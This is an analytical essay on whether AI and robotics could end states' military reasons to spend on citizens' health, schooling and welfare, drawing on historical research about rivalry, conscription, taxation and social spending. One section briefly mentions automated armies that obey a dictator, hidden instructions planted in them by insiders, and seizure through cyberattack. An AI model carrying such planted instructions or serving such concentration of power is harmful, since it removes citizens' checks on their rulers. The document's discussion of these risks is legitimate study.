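# Whether advanced AI separates national military power from citizens' welfare and human capital

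## What would it mean for military power not to depend on citizens?

For about two centuries, governments that expected war have had a practical reason to want large, healthy and educated populations. Children whom the state vaccinated and taught later served in its army, worked in its arms factories and paid the taxes that funded both. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now argue that this reason could disappear. If machines can fight, manufacture and do research, a government could be militarily strong even if its citizens were sick, uneducated or few. Spending on them would leave less for weapons, and a rival that spent less on its own people would gain a military advantage.

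Military power is a state's ability to defeat, deter or coerce armed opponents. A big budget or a big army does not guarantee it. Human capital is the economists' term for a population's health, schooling and skills, considered as something that spending can build up. Welfare spending is public spending on citizens' health, schooling, income and care, and only part of it, such as measles vaccination or secondary schooling, builds human capital. A pension for an eighty-year-old may be a good use of money, but it does not build human capital.

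The last term, decoupling, means the gradual weakening of the link between a state's military power and its citizens' numbers, health, schooling and consent. Decoupling can be partial, or happen in some respects and not others, and most of the disagreement is about how far it could go.

### What states have needed people for

The oldest military need for citizens is for large numbers of soldiers. A mass army takes in a large share of a country's young men, usually by conscription, and revolutionary France set the pattern with its levée en masse of 1793. The Washington think tank CNAS (2018) credits the First Industrial Revolution with making mobilization on that scale possible. As weapons grew more complicated, armies also came to need soldiers who could read a manual, repair an engine or work out a gun's range, which required years of schooling before they joined. Behind the front, a state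 at war needs workers to make shells and vehicles, scientists and engineers to design them, and taxpayers to pay for it all.

Military power also depends on people going along with the war. Conscripts have to report for duty, and in democracies, voters have to tolerate governments that fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and that democracies collect most of their taxes through voluntary compliance, backed by the threat of coercion.

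All this depends on four properties of a population: its size, health, education and consent. They are easy to treat as one because the mass army needed all of them at once, but new technology could make a state need some more and others less. If remotely piloted aircraft replaced most infantry, the state would need fewer people and could accept recruits in poorer physical health, but its pilots and technicians would need more schooling than riflemen did. If AI systems instead took over weapons design while soldiers still held trenches, education would matter less, while numbers and fitness would matter as much as ever.

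A state can have everything else it needs to fight a war and still lack its citizens' consent. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* observes that "wars without body bags" appeal to nations with shrinking populations and to nations whose rich publics dislike conflict. A shortage of young people is a different problem from their unwillingness to fight, even if robots would solve both.

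It also matters whether a state needs most of its people or only some. A government might depend completely on, say, twenty thousand chip designers and AI researchers and still get no military benefit from schooling most of its children. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of what automation might do to democracy, von Knebel (2026) accepts that human talent remains a key bottleneck in AI development, but adds that this does not require large parts of the population to be highly educated. One reply is that nobody knows in advance which children will become the engineers, so a state has to school many to find a few. This reply is weaker if a state can identify them early and cheaply.

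### The argument in six steps

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Rivalry among states rewards military power. States with more of it survive, expand or find imitators more often than states with less.
2. People have been an input to military power, as soldiers, workers, researchers, taxpayers and consenting citizens.
3. Part of welfare spending therefore paid for itself in military strength, because it produced more people, or fitter, better-schooled and more willing ones.
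4. AI and robots can replace people as that input.
5. Welfare spending then becomes a cost with no military return.
6. States that cut it gain on states that do not.

Spending on citizens becomes a pure cost to military power only if machines replace everything citizens contribute to it. If robots replace front-line soldiers but the government still depends on income tax, schools and hospitals still add to military strength by supporting tax revenue. If machines replace everything except citizens' consent, a government may need to keep its citizens content but not educated, which would favour cash payments and cheap fuel over universities. So partial decoupling might change how governments divide their spending on citizens before it changes the total.

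The word "part" in the third premise also matters, because pensions and care for the old never trained soldiers. Any military return they had came through consent, since people may fight more willingly for a state that looks after their parents. Much of a modern welfare budget was arguably already a military cost, and rich states have sustained it without collapsing. Anyone who expects rivalry between states to eliminate welfare has to explain why it has not eliminated this spending.

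### What evidence would count

The premises are claims of very different kinds, and no single body of evidence could settle them together.

Scholars of international relations commonly assume that states look first to their own strength when no authority stands above them, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from this assumption. Historical work gives it some support. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had competitive advantages over other forms of organization, including a greater capacity to wage war, which went with the economic order they imposed inside their borders. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power in the international system was less concentrated. It explains this by arguing that governments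 adopt technology to avoid being open to attack or coercion. This is good evidence that rivalry speeds up the adoption of technology, but much weaker evidence that it would make states give up schools, since for most of that period a government could adopt new technology and support schools.

A historian could test whether, and how much, military power depended on people by checking whether better-schooled armies win more often when their equipment is equal, and by counting the workers needed to support each soldier. Showing that welfare spending was worth its cost requires further evidence that threatened governments spent more on schooling or health than safe ones did, or at least that this spending made them stronger. The historical record on this is mixed.

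How far machines can replace people in military work is a question of engineering and of evidence from current wars. It can be measured by how many people are needed to build, launch, steer and repair an uncrewed system, meaning a vehicle, aircraft or vessel with nobody aboard. A drone operated by a crew on the ground keeps soldiers out of danger but still needs them. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, could reduce the crew further. The same measure applies to factories and to compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems.

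The closest real cases for the claim that welfare would become a pure cost are states that gave up mass armies and states that live on oil revenue. The final premise, that welfare-cutting states would gain on the others, is the hardest to test because nobody has seen a contest between automated armies. It rests on models and analogies, and on two conditions. The government that cuts welfare has to spend the savings on arms rather than on palaces or tax relief, and a small military advantage has to matter. Such an advantage may matter very little against a state whose nuclear weapons already deter invasion.

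A child who starts school at six is at least twelve years away from being a soldier, and further from being an engineer, so a government setting its school budget in 2026 has to predict what armies will need in the late 2030s and after. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economic version of this problem, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment". Once people expect machines to take over a kind of work, firms and individuals stop paying to train humans for it, well before the machines can do it. Defence planners could do the same, based on a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

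### Where the argument comes from

Parts of the argument predate today's AI systems. In 2017 Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, in the Belfer Center's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, predicted that population size would become less important for national power and that small countries with an edge in AI would "punch far above their weight". They also warned that automation might bring developed countries something like the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich states to serve their citizens poorly. Their summary lists these predictions together but does not connect them. Allen and Chan expected AI to resemble the First Industrial Revolution in making population matter less. The comparison is awkward because CNAS credits the same revolution with the mass army. Both can be right, since industry let a small country beat a large agrarian one, then made population matter again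 once its rivals had industry too. If AI follows that course, population could lose its importance for a generation and recover some of it later. *National Power After AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more guarded and notes that industrialization changed the sources of national power in waves over decades.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the spread of the vote largely by the calculations of elites, who conceded it when refusing became more dangerous than agreeing. Industrial economies tipped that balance because factory owners profited from an educated workforce, strikes in cities did real damage, and governments needed the men they were conscripting. Under full automation, employers would not need educated workers, strikes would not hurt employers, and citizens could no longer put pressure on governments by resisting conscription. In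 *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) makes the general point that the past two centuries favoured labour and liberal institutions, but that this arguably depended on their being economic and military complements to the technology of the time, which may not last.

In a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, von Knebel describes enfranchisement, the extension of the vote, as giving states an "evolutionary advantage" over their rivals. Leaders needed willing citizens for large armies, and political rights were a credible way to compensate them; European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Wars also cost money, and citizens asked for the vote in return for higher taxes. Von Knebel argues that once drones do most of the fighting, "enfranchisement as compensation for conscription will become obsolete." The exchange of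 votes for taxes might last longer and continue to give citizens some protection.

Von Knebel doubts that rulers gave up power mainly because they feared armed citizens, since countries with many guns are not noticeably more democratic, and so gives more weight to foreign threats. Von Knebel also considers drones unlikely to replace all military personnel in the near term, though the works cited for this date from 2010 and 2014, before the drone warfare of the 2020s. The paper is also about voting rather than welfare spending, so applying its argument to welfare requires assuming that citizens who lose political power also lose their schools and clinics. Von Knebel allows that autocrats might instead maintain basic services to secure their rule, as the Gulf states do, and that such regimes might be the most stable of all.

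*Gradual Disempowerment* gives the broadest version of this argument. In its chapter on states, Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their people less because constitutions require it than because they depend on them for labour, taxes and military service. They think this dependence may be a more important check on governments than elections, though it is less visible. They describe how AI could weaken it in tax revenue, the security apparatus and the legal system. The chapter has little on war between states. Its pages on the security apparatus deal mostly with what a government can do to its own population, and competition with foreign powers appears as one of three motives for adopting AI, alongside cheaper administration and tighter control. They also predict that decision-makers who resist replacing humans will give way to those who do not. This outlines the premise that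 rivalry puts states that are generous to their citizens at a disadvantage, but the chapter does not develop it for armies and budgets.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a state that draws its revenue from AI to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil and has little need to tax its citizens' work. They argue that the AI-funded state would likewise lose its incentive to invest in ordinary people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) repeats the comparison but overstates it by counting Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine come closest to the military argument when they warn that a state which taxed its AI companies to fund a universal basic income could fall behind states that did not. They cite *Anarchy as Architect*, by Morgan MacInnes and colleagues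 (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), which argues that states cannot freely choose their internal structure because it has to be competitive with those of other states. One of the paper's examples is that inequality fell when iron, which was common enough to arm whole infantries, took over from bronze, which was so scarce that it armed only a small chariot-riding elite.

There are two arguments here, and they rest on different assumptions. In the domestic argument, rulers stop looking after citizens because they no longer need them, which assumes that the rulers would rather not look after them. The argument from rivalry doesn't assume bad intentions. A government could care a great deal about its people and still find that every hospital it built left it more exposed to a neighbour that built none. Good institutions at home are a remedy for the first problem, but they do less about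 the second because the pressure comes from abroad.

### Why obedient machines do not solve it

Much research on AI safety tries to make AI systems do what their owners intend. Success would not undermine the six premises, because none of them depends on a machine disobeying. People in office would decide to automate an army, shift spending from clinics to data centres or match a rival's cuts, and a perfectly obedient system would carry out those decisions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions "not sufficient".

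An obedient automated force may even leave citizens worse off, because some of their influence has come from soldiers who might refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues describe two checks on a government that relies on human forces: it cannot do too much harm to the part of the population it recruits from, and its forces can refuse an order. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who escapes both checks with an automated army and police that follow every command and put down any uprising. The same work notes that such a force could also endanger the dictator, because insiders could plant hidden instructions in it and an enemy could seize it intact through a cyberattack, which no one can do to a human army overnight. A cautious ruler might keep a small number of people in the ranks for that reason alone.

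Rivalry, however, encourages militaries to rely less on people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders who compare human operators with faster and possibly cheaper AI systems will conclude that the machines should replace them, and that holding back may come to look irresponsible. The paper proposes an unusual remedy, in which each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. Each country would do this without trusting those humans, because an enemy soldier can at least feel compassion, while a system built to pursue military objectives may not.

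## Did military rivalry ever reward schooling and welfare?

A government that fears its neighbours may help its own people for any of three reasons. The first is investment, since literate, healthy people make better soldiers and munitions workers. The second is bargaining, in which people asked to fight demand the vote, a pension or a recognized trade union in return. The third is compensation, which has more to do with taxing the rich than with helping the poor. If the state drafts poor men to fight, voters may think it fair that the rich contribute more money.

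Automated weapons would affect each of these three mechanisms differently, so it matters which were at work and how strongly. Investing in people adds to military power only while their skills help win wars. Bargaining works only if the government needs its people's cooperation to fight. Compensation depends on some people sacrificing more than others, which may not happen in a war without conscripts.

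### Rivalry and primary schools

*Education and military rivalry* (2019), by the economists Aghion, Jaravel and colleagues, is the fullest test of the investment argument. They used data on education in European countries over the last 150 years and in a much larger set of countries after the Second World War. They found that countries under military threat invested more in education, and that democracies invested less than autocracies but responded more strongly to threats. In a 2014 version of the paper, they reported the same three patterns, with somewhat different estimates, from 137 countries between 1830 and 2001.

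Rivalry here includes more than war. The 2014 version uses a list by the political scientist William Thompson, who read diplomatic histories to find pairs of states whose leaders saw each other as competitors, enemies and threats that might become military. By this definition, countries had a rival in about half of the years covered, but had fought a war in the previous decade in only 16% of them. Aghion and colleagues left out the years in which a country was at war.

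They then compared each country with itself at other times, adjusting for worldwide changes in each year, population growth and military spending. A country had about 55 more primary pupils per 10,000 inhabitants when it had a rival, which is about 5% of the average of 1,054. It had about 102 more if it had fought a war in the previous ten years. Countries also seem to have responded to their rivals' schooling, since a country had about 19 more pupils per 10,000 for every 100 more in its main rival. For a given level of threat, though, higher military spending went with lower enrolment, which suggests that armies and schools competed for the same money.

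Aghion and colleagues also found that the link between rivalry and schooling depended on democracy, which they scored from −10 for full autocracy to +10 for full democracy. In countries without a rival, each step towards democracy went with about 18 fewer pupils per 10,000, perhaps because elected leaders expect to leave office before schooling pays off. In countries with a rival, the change per step was about 22 pupils higher, which made it slightly positive. Taken literally, these estimates mean that a rival went with some 317 more pupils per 10,000 in a full democracy and about 129 fewer in a full autocracy. Rivalry would then have rewarded schooling mainly where rulers were already accountable.

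Aghion and colleagues explain this with a model in which a country has two equal groups, the rulers' own and everyone else. If a share *a* of one group and a share *b* of the other make an effort in a war, the chance of winning is proportional to *a*^σ + *b*^σ. With σ below 1, the first people in each group to make an effort add the most to the chance of winning, so the rulers' group cannot easily make up for the others' reluctance. Constraints on the rulers guarantee the others a share of national output, so the others have more to lose from defeat and fight harder, and schooling them is more worthwhile. Aghion and colleagues call it pivotal that the others' effort is indispensable, and they warn that their conclusions "change dramatically" if σ equals 1, a case they associate with medieval warfare. An automated army could bring back something like the medieval case, since the rulers would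 need little effort from anyone outside their own group.

Rivalry and schooling may be correlated without one causing the other. A nationalist government, for example, might build schools and provoke rivals for the same reason. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at rivalries between a country's neighbours and third countries, excluding any that involved the country itself. Such rivalries were associated with about 110 more pupils per 10,000. When they used these outside rivalries to isolate the effect of a country's own rivalries (the "instrumental variable" method), the estimate rose to 837 more pupils per 10,000, fifteen times the estimate from the simple comparison. They suggest that errors in measuring rivalry had hidden much of the effect. The direction of the effect is informative, but its size, four-fifths of average enrolment, is hard to believe.

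That estimate also excludes Western Europe and the Eastern bloc between 1950 and 1990, on the grounds that the American and Soviet alliances dominated rivalries there. The web appendix to *Education and Military Rivalry* reports that the instruments become weak when these countries are included, meaning that neighbours' rivalries no longer predict a country's own rivalries well enough to be useful. The estimated effect becomes 5,115 primary school pupils per 10,000 inhabitants, or more than half the population.

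Two further checks should lower confidence in the simple comparison. A country's enrolment changes little from one year to the next, so 40 years of French data provide far fewer than 40 independent pieces of evidence. When Aghion and colleagues corrected for this by grouping the years by country, most of their 2014 results lost statistical significance. When they allowed each country a different baseline before and after 1950, the estimate for rivalry itself, at the middle of the democracy scale, fell from 94 pupils to 8, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The stronger response in democracies remained, as did a small effect of having a rival with a larger army.

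For the investment to make military sense, schooling must also have helped states win wars. Among countries that went to war within ten years, those with higher enrolment won more often. An extra 100 pupils per 10,000 was associated with roughly a third to a half higher odds of victory, while military spending per head did not predict victory. This gives the argument some support, but the same war can enter the data up to ten times, once for each year before it broke out, and the comparison does not control for national income, which pays for both schools and weapons. Battlefield evidence is needed to show whether schooling makes individual soldiers fight better.

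In data from after 1945, military rivalry was associated with higher school enrolment only once industry made up roughly a fifth to a quarter of a country's output. Aghion and colleagues take this as a sign that skills mattered, since armies had wanted discipline and patriotism for centuries without kings providing mass schooling. This matters for AI because, if industrial weapons created the military demand for schooling, different weapons could end it.

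### France and Japan

France is a standard example of a state that expanded schooling after a military defeat. In the 1860s, when about a fifth of the population spoke only a local dialect, Napoleon III's education minister, Victor Duruy, proposed sweeping school reforms but could not get them through. In September 1870 the Prussians captured the emperor at Sedan, and much of the French elite credited Prussia's success to its schools and universities. As education minister, Jules Ferry abolished fees in public elementary schools in 1881, made schooling compulsory from six to thirteen in 1882, and in 1883 required a school in every village with more than twenty children of school age. Lessons stressed history, geography and the duty to defend the country, and gymnastics was meant to prepare boys for the army.

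Primary enrolment in France rose by about a fifth, from 1,176 per 10,000 inhabitants in 1870 to 1,430 in 1912. That is a smaller increase than the fame of the Ferry laws might suggest. France already had many schools, and the laws also changed what children learned. The defeat by Prussia also replaced the Second Empire with a republic, so France's experience alone cannot separate the effect of military fear from that of democracy.

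Japan is a clearer case, because its rulers expanded schooling without first becoming democratic. In 1853 the United States sent warships to demand that Japan open to trade. Reformers who took power in 1868 sent delegations to study Western schools, and some delegates concluded that mass schooling and mass conscription were sources of Western power. In 1872 the government made four years of elementary school compulsory. In protest, crowds destroyed at least two thousand schools, close to a tenth of the total, and other families kept their children at home. Aghion and colleagues report that enrolment still rose from 28.1% of school-age children in 1873 to 98.1% in 1910. By then, Japan had defeated both China and Russia in war.

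The army's need for literate soldiers does not easily explain why women's literacy in Japan rose from 8% to 68% between 1865 and 1910, because Japan did not conscript women. The state may still have had a military reason to educate them, since they could work in factories and raise patriotic sons, but that reason is less direct.

Both countries had also just been through fighting at home. Japan's new rulers came to power in a civil war, and the French army crushed the Paris Commune, a revolutionary government in the capital, within months of the defeat by Prussia. A minister in either country who wanted loyal, disciplined children could have been worried about foreign enemies or about revolt at home.

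### Schools against rebellion

In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), the political scientist Paglayan argues that rulers built schools mainly to keep order among their own people. In her account, mass violence at home made elites anxious about the moral character of the poor and doubtful that repression or concessions alone would keep order, so they used schools to teach the next generation to obey. Her evidence comes from Europe and Latin America between 1828 and 2015. Primary schooling there expanded after civil wars, according to The UCSD Guardian's *UCSD Research Argues Mass Education Was Founded to Indoctrinate Students* (2022). Her later book, *Raised to Obey*, uses enrolment figures for forty-two countries in Europe and the Americas, according to Review of Democracy's *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?* (2025).

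On this account, schools were meant to teach obedience through their routine as well as their moral lessons. In UC San Diego's *Education Systems Were First Designed to Suppress Dissent*, Paglayan says politicians expected children to learn good behaviour by sitting still, keeping to a schedule and marching in silence between rooms. Some rulers feared that pupils would learn too much. Econlib's *Obedience School* quotes her on a Prussian king who worried that educated peasants would leave for the cities, so his advisers proposed a separate rural curriculum that would be useless for getting a city job. Children in such schools count towards enrolment but gain little human capital, so even a strong link between rivalry and enrolment would not prove that states were building skills.

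In Education Next (2025), Zimmerman objects that most of Paglayan's data comes from Europe and Latin America and that her American examples look cherry-picked. For instance, Paglayan quotes Thomas Jefferson on schools as guarantors of peace and order but leaves out his claim that education would teach citizens to keep watch on those in power. The reformer Jane Addams and the abolitionist Frederick Douglass also campaigned for public schools, and neither wanted docile pupils.

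Her theory and the military one are compatible, because a state can fear invasion and revolt at the same time, but they are hard to tell apart. Aghion and colleagues say their data cannot separate the wish for skilled soldiers from the wish for disciplined or patriotic ones, and their 2014 estimates do not account for civil wars. Some of the schooling they attribute to foreign rivals may therefore have been a response to unrest at home.

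If Paglayan is right, a state that no longer needed soldiers would still have a reason to run schools, which is to teach obedience. Automated policing could weaken that reason too. Rulers turned to schools because they doubted that force was enough. Cameras, software that scans everyone's messages and robots that always follow orders would make force more dependable. A school also takes a decade or more to produce an obedient adult, whereas a surveillance system can identify a rebel within a day. But a population that does not want to rebel is cheaper to govern than one that has to be watched, and few places other than schools give a state every child's attention for years. Rulers might well keep schools open but drop the demanding subjects. Enrolment would then hold up even though schooling had lost most of what parents and employers value in it.

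### Fit recruits and wartime promises

Nineteenth-century armies examined every conscript, which gave governments their first good statistics on the health of ordinary young men, and the results alarmed them. In 1912, 70% of recruits in Austria-Hungary failed their first physical examination. Britain did not yet have conscription, but between 1897 and 1901 doctors rejected nearly half of the men who volunteered in industrial cities such as York, Leeds and Sheffield.

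In several countries this led to social reform. A Prussian general warned the king in 1828 that child labour in the textile mills was depriving the army of recruits in the Rhineland, and his warning led to Germany's first labour protection law, which banned employing children under nine. In Japan, where 40% of young men failed the draft examination in 1935, senior officers pressed for a health ministry. Within about three years the country had a welfare ministry and a new national health insurance law.

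It is harder to know how often the army's needs caused a reform and how often they gave reformers an argument for something they already wanted. In Sweden in 1935, Gunnar and Alva Myrdal used the falling birth rate, which conservatives had traditionally seen as a threat to the nation's military survival, to argue for a social democratic programme. Sweden then stayed out of the Second World War and still built a large welfare state.

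Bargaining is easiest to see during the world wars. In 1916 the German government obliged men between 17 and 60 to work in the arms industry. In exchange it gave unions seats on arbitration boards and workers their own committees in large firms, because, as Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg admitted, it could not win the war with the working class against it. The government made this bargain because it needed workers as much as soldiers. A strike in a shell factory could do as much damage as a mutiny, so even if robots replaced soldiers, workers would keep some leverage for as long as people built the robots.

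During the wars, however, governments mostly promised rewards for later. They put military spending first while the fighting lasted, and social spending stagnated or fell in many countries. The later rewards included votes for working-class men and for women after 1918, British public housing, and the benefits and college places that the United States offered 7.8 million veterans of the Second World War. Much of the new spending also went to widows, orphans and disabled men. This spending met needs that the war had created but, except perhaps through soldiers' goodwill, did little to strengthen the army for the next war.

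The bargain over votes did not lead directly to more schooling, either. Aghion and colleagues found that primary enrolment fell with democracy in countries without a military rival. It should have risen if newly enfranchised people had used their votes to demand primary education. People who win the vote by fighting may ask for other things first, and parents who need money now may prefer cash to schooling that brings benefits in fifteen years.

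### Taxing those who did not fight

Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* that mobilization for mass war led people to demand heavier taxes on the wealthy so that the burden of war would be shared more fairly. Between 1913 and 1920, the top rate of income tax rose from 4% to 63% in countries that mobilized for the First World War and from 10% to 17% in countries that did not, according to *Taxation as Compensation*, The New Rambler's review of their later book. If top rates would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both groups, mobilization added about 52 percentage points.

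Scheve and Stasavage tested the argument against the more familiar one, that the poor taxed the rich once they could vote. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, they studied inheritance tax rates in about 20 countries between 1816 and 2000, and compared how rates changed in countries that extended the vote or mobilized for mass war with how they changed elsewhere. Wars with mass mobilization raised the top rates substantially, while democracy had no consistent effect.

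Countries that conscripted millions also borrowed heavily, sometimes more than 150% of a year's national output. A government that deep in debt will tax the rich because they have money, whatever anyone thinks about fairness. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, separated the debt explanation from the fairness explanation by comparing British constituencies, which shared the same national debt but lost different numbers of local men. Tchaouchev matched the home addresses of 839,626 dead British soldiers to census records and calculated a death rate among conscripts for each of the 509 constituencies in England and Wales.

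For each percentage point increase in that death rate, left-wing parties gained an extra 0.47 points of the vote between 1918 and 1935. If the rate had been one standard deviation (about three points) higher everywhere, left-wing candidates would have won 91 more seats over the period's seven general elections, or about thirteen per election. Members of parliament from harder-hit constituencies were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives, who traditionally opposed such taxes. These results are good evidence that the deaths themselves mattered, though Tchaouchev thinks debt probably mattered too. In Germany, however, research that Tchaouchev cites found more support for the extreme right in places that had lost more men.

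Dorr and Shin (2020) studied up to 18 countries in *War, inequality, and taxation* and concluded that mass war raised taxes on the wealthy only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. If AI concentrates wealth further, elites will be better able to prevent such taxes, even in a war fought with conscripts.

A war fought by machines would remove most of the case for taxing the rich as compensation, because no class of citizens would have fought and died while another stayed home. Other arguments for taxing the rich would remain, such as the claim, which Scheve and Stasavage also discuss, that people should pay according to their means regardless of who served. On their evidence, however, the unfairness of conscription produced the highest tax rates.

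### How much rivalry can explain

For primary schooling, the simple estimate of 55 pupils per 10,000 is a reasonable starting point. It equals a little over a fifth of the rise in French enrolment between 1870 and 1912. The estimates imply a much larger effect in the most democratic countries, nearly a third of average enrolment, but imply that a rival lowered enrolment in the most autocratic ones. The method compares countries and periods, so it removes any rise that happened everywhere at once. If fear of war led all of Europe to copy Prussia's schools, the estimate would miss part of that effect, and the true figure would be higher. The fragile statistics and Paglayan's work on civil wars suggest it could be lower. It seems plausible that rivalry accounts for a minority of the growth in primary schooling and that it affected when governments acted more than whether they ever would.

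Mass war probably explains most of the sharp rise in taxes on the rich after 1914. The growth of welfare spending as a whole is harder to attribute. War sped it up and gave central governments the revenue to pay for it, but economic growth, trade unions and political parties also contributed, and neutral countries built similar systems. Germany had introduced health insurance and old-age pensions in peacetime, in the 1880s, largely to keep workers away from socialism.

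None of these estimates covers what rich states now spend most of their social budgets on, such as pensions and medical care for the old. The best evidence for a military return concerns teaching six-year-olds to read, one of the cheapest services a modern state provides.

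## What happened to welfare when mass armies ended?

Rich countries have already made their military power less dependent on mass recruitment. Between 1960 and 2011, Britain, the United States, France, Germany and many others stopped conscripting young men and came to rely on much smaller professional forces. Welfare spending more than doubled as a share of national income between 1960 and 2000, and it has not fallen back since. If it had depended on the army's need for recruits, it would probably have stalled or fallen.

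What this implies for AI depends partly on why armies shrank. Some possible reasons would also have made military weakness less dangerous for a state.

### Why armies grew and then shrank

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage collected figures on army size and mobilization rates (military personnel as a share of population) for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They used only the 443 observations from years when a country was at war, and looked for lasting changes after three dates.

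| Date | Change in wartime army size | Change in mobilization rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1789, French Revolution | 24,000 lower (not statistically significant) | 0.3 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| 1859, first major use of railways in war | 2.03 million higher | 2.1 points higher |
| 1970, modern cruise missiles | 1.17 million lower | 2.0 points lower |

In the eighteenth century, the average great power at war had 1.6% of its population in uniform. That share more than doubled after 1859 and fell back to roughly its eighteenth-century level after 1970.

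The lack of a break at 1789 is surprising, because the levée en masse of 1793 is usually considered the birth of the mass army. France had 732,000 soldiers in 1794, twice its previous peak, in 1747. But its population had also grown, so the mobilization rate was only about 60% higher than in 1747, at 2.7%, and by 1797 it had fallen to 1.4%. Napoleon later sustained rates above 2%, but he let rich men pay substitutes to serve for them. The journal version, *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), also reports little evidence that the Revolution was a turning point.

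Before railways, food was the main limit on the size of armies. Supplies had to come by wagon or from the surrounding farmland, and a very large army soon used up what was nearby. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Trains could carry far more men, shells and food, and the telegraph let generals command the much larger armies that resulted. By 1918 the French army was 6.6 times as large as in 1812 and included more than 15% of the population.

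Later advances in communications and guidance made mass armies less useful. Radar, lasers, computers and satellites let armies hit distant targets precisely, so they needed fewer soldiers near the front. Large concentrations of troops also became easier to destroy. Soviet plans for a European war relied on pushing a mass army quickly westwards, and from the late 1970s Soviet planners feared that American precision weapons would stop it.

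The size of an army also affects how a state recruits it. Paying millions of soldiers what they could earn elsewhere would require crippling taxes, so states usually conscript armies of that size, though they can hire an army of two hundred thousand. Onorato and colleagues found that countries with longer railway networks were more likely to have universal conscription, in which the rich could no longer buy their way out, and that literacy was associated with larger armies only where railways were extensive. They treat literacy as a rough measure of nationalism, but note that states may instead have schooled people to field effective mass armies.

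### Railways, missiles and nuclear weapons

Onorato and colleagues are more confident in their result for railways than in the one for missiles. An extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for population, income, literacy and democracy. Earlier research had found that governments expecting war tended to nationalize their railways without building more of them, which counts against the possibility that states built the track because they were planning big wars. The pattern also held in a wider set of 60 countries. In Britain, the army grew by 1,231% between 1813 and 1917, while the navy, which relied much less on trains, grew by a little over 150%.

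The evidence linking missiles to smaller armies is weaker. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the link disappears when both world wars are excluded from the data. Countries that acquired cruise missiles were not clearly more likely to end conscription.

Nuclear weapons may explain the decline just as well. Onorato and colleagues got similar results when they used nuclear weapons in place of cruise missiles in their analysis. They also used a statistical procedure to find when the size of Britain's forces changed most, which gave 1914 and 1954. The second date is well before modern cruise missiles and two years after Britain's first nuclear test. But it is also a year after the Korean War ended, so the timing in Britain alone can't establish what caused the decline.

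A government with precise missiles needs fewer recruits, but a rival with better missiles can still defeat it. A government with nuclear weapons can deter an invader without matching the invader's army, so it has less to fear from falling behind in other weapons. If nuclear weapons ended the mass army, they removed a military reason to spend on citizens' welfare, but they also removed much of the danger of spending on welfare instead of on weapons. Autonomous weapons might remove the military reason without reducing the danger.

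Technology cannot explain exactly when each country gave up the draft. Britain ended it in 1960 and the United States in 1973, towards the end of an unpopular war in Vietnam. France released its last conscripts in 2001. Germany suspended its draft by a law of April 2011. It also lost the 52 local offices that had registered and examined recruits, according to a report by a committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament. German men remained liable for service in principle, but the state no longer knew how many were fit or willing.

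### Social spending after 1960

The OECD, an organization of 38 mostly rich democracies, publishes the standard figures on public social spending. They cover pensions, health care, family and unemployment benefits, housing and similar programmes, but exclude schools, the kind of spending with the best-documented link to military rivalry.

In the 17 countries with data for the whole period, social spending rose from 7.9% of GDP in 1960 to 17.9% in 2000, according to the OECD's *Social spending*. The average across all OECD members was 20% in 2019. It jumped to 23% in 2020, during the pandemic, and fell to an estimated 20.5% in 2022. The OECD's *New Frontiers for Social Policy* (2025) gives the latest average as 21.0%, based mostly on 2024 data.

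Mobilization rates fell. The United States had about 2.5 million people on active duty in 1960, or 1.4% of its population, and now has about 1.3 million, or 0.4%. West Germany had roughly 0.8% of its population in uniform in the 1980s, and Germany today has about 0.2%.

The end of the draft had no obvious effect on spending in individual countries. France spent 11.5% of GDP on cash pensions in 2000, just before its last conscripts went home, and 13.4% in 2022. Germany spent 10.7% in 2010 and 10.8% in 2021. These figures come from the OECD's *Public expenditure on pensions*.

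Countries that still conscript do not consistently spend more on welfare. Israel and South Korea both have dangerous neighbours and long compulsory service, and they spend 16.3% and 15.3% of GDP on social programmes. France, which has no conscripts, spends 30.6%, while Finland, which has kept the draft and has a long border with Russia, spends 31.4%. Part of the gap exists because Israel's population is relatively young and South Korea set up its main public pension only in 1988.

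### How much goes to the old

Cash pensions for old people and survivors cost 8.1% of GDP in the average OECD country, up from 6.7% in 2000. Housing help and other non-cash benefits bring the total to 8.5%, or about two-fifths of all public social spending. The OECD's *Old age pensions*, which uses a different set of accounts and includes long-term care, puts the cost at 9.4% of GDP in 2023, or about a fifth of government spending.

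Even these figures are too low, because they leave out most medical care. Health was the second-largest item in the OECD (2020) figures, at 5.6% of GDP, and old people use a disproportionate amount of care. Around half of social spending probably goes to people who are too old to fight and have mostly stopped working.

This spending adds little to military power and competes with defence for the same taxes. A country that spends 2% of GDP on its armed forces and 21% on social programmes could double its defence budget by cutting social programmes by a tenth. Governments have had that option for decades and almost none took it, even when Soviet divisions were stationed in East Germany.

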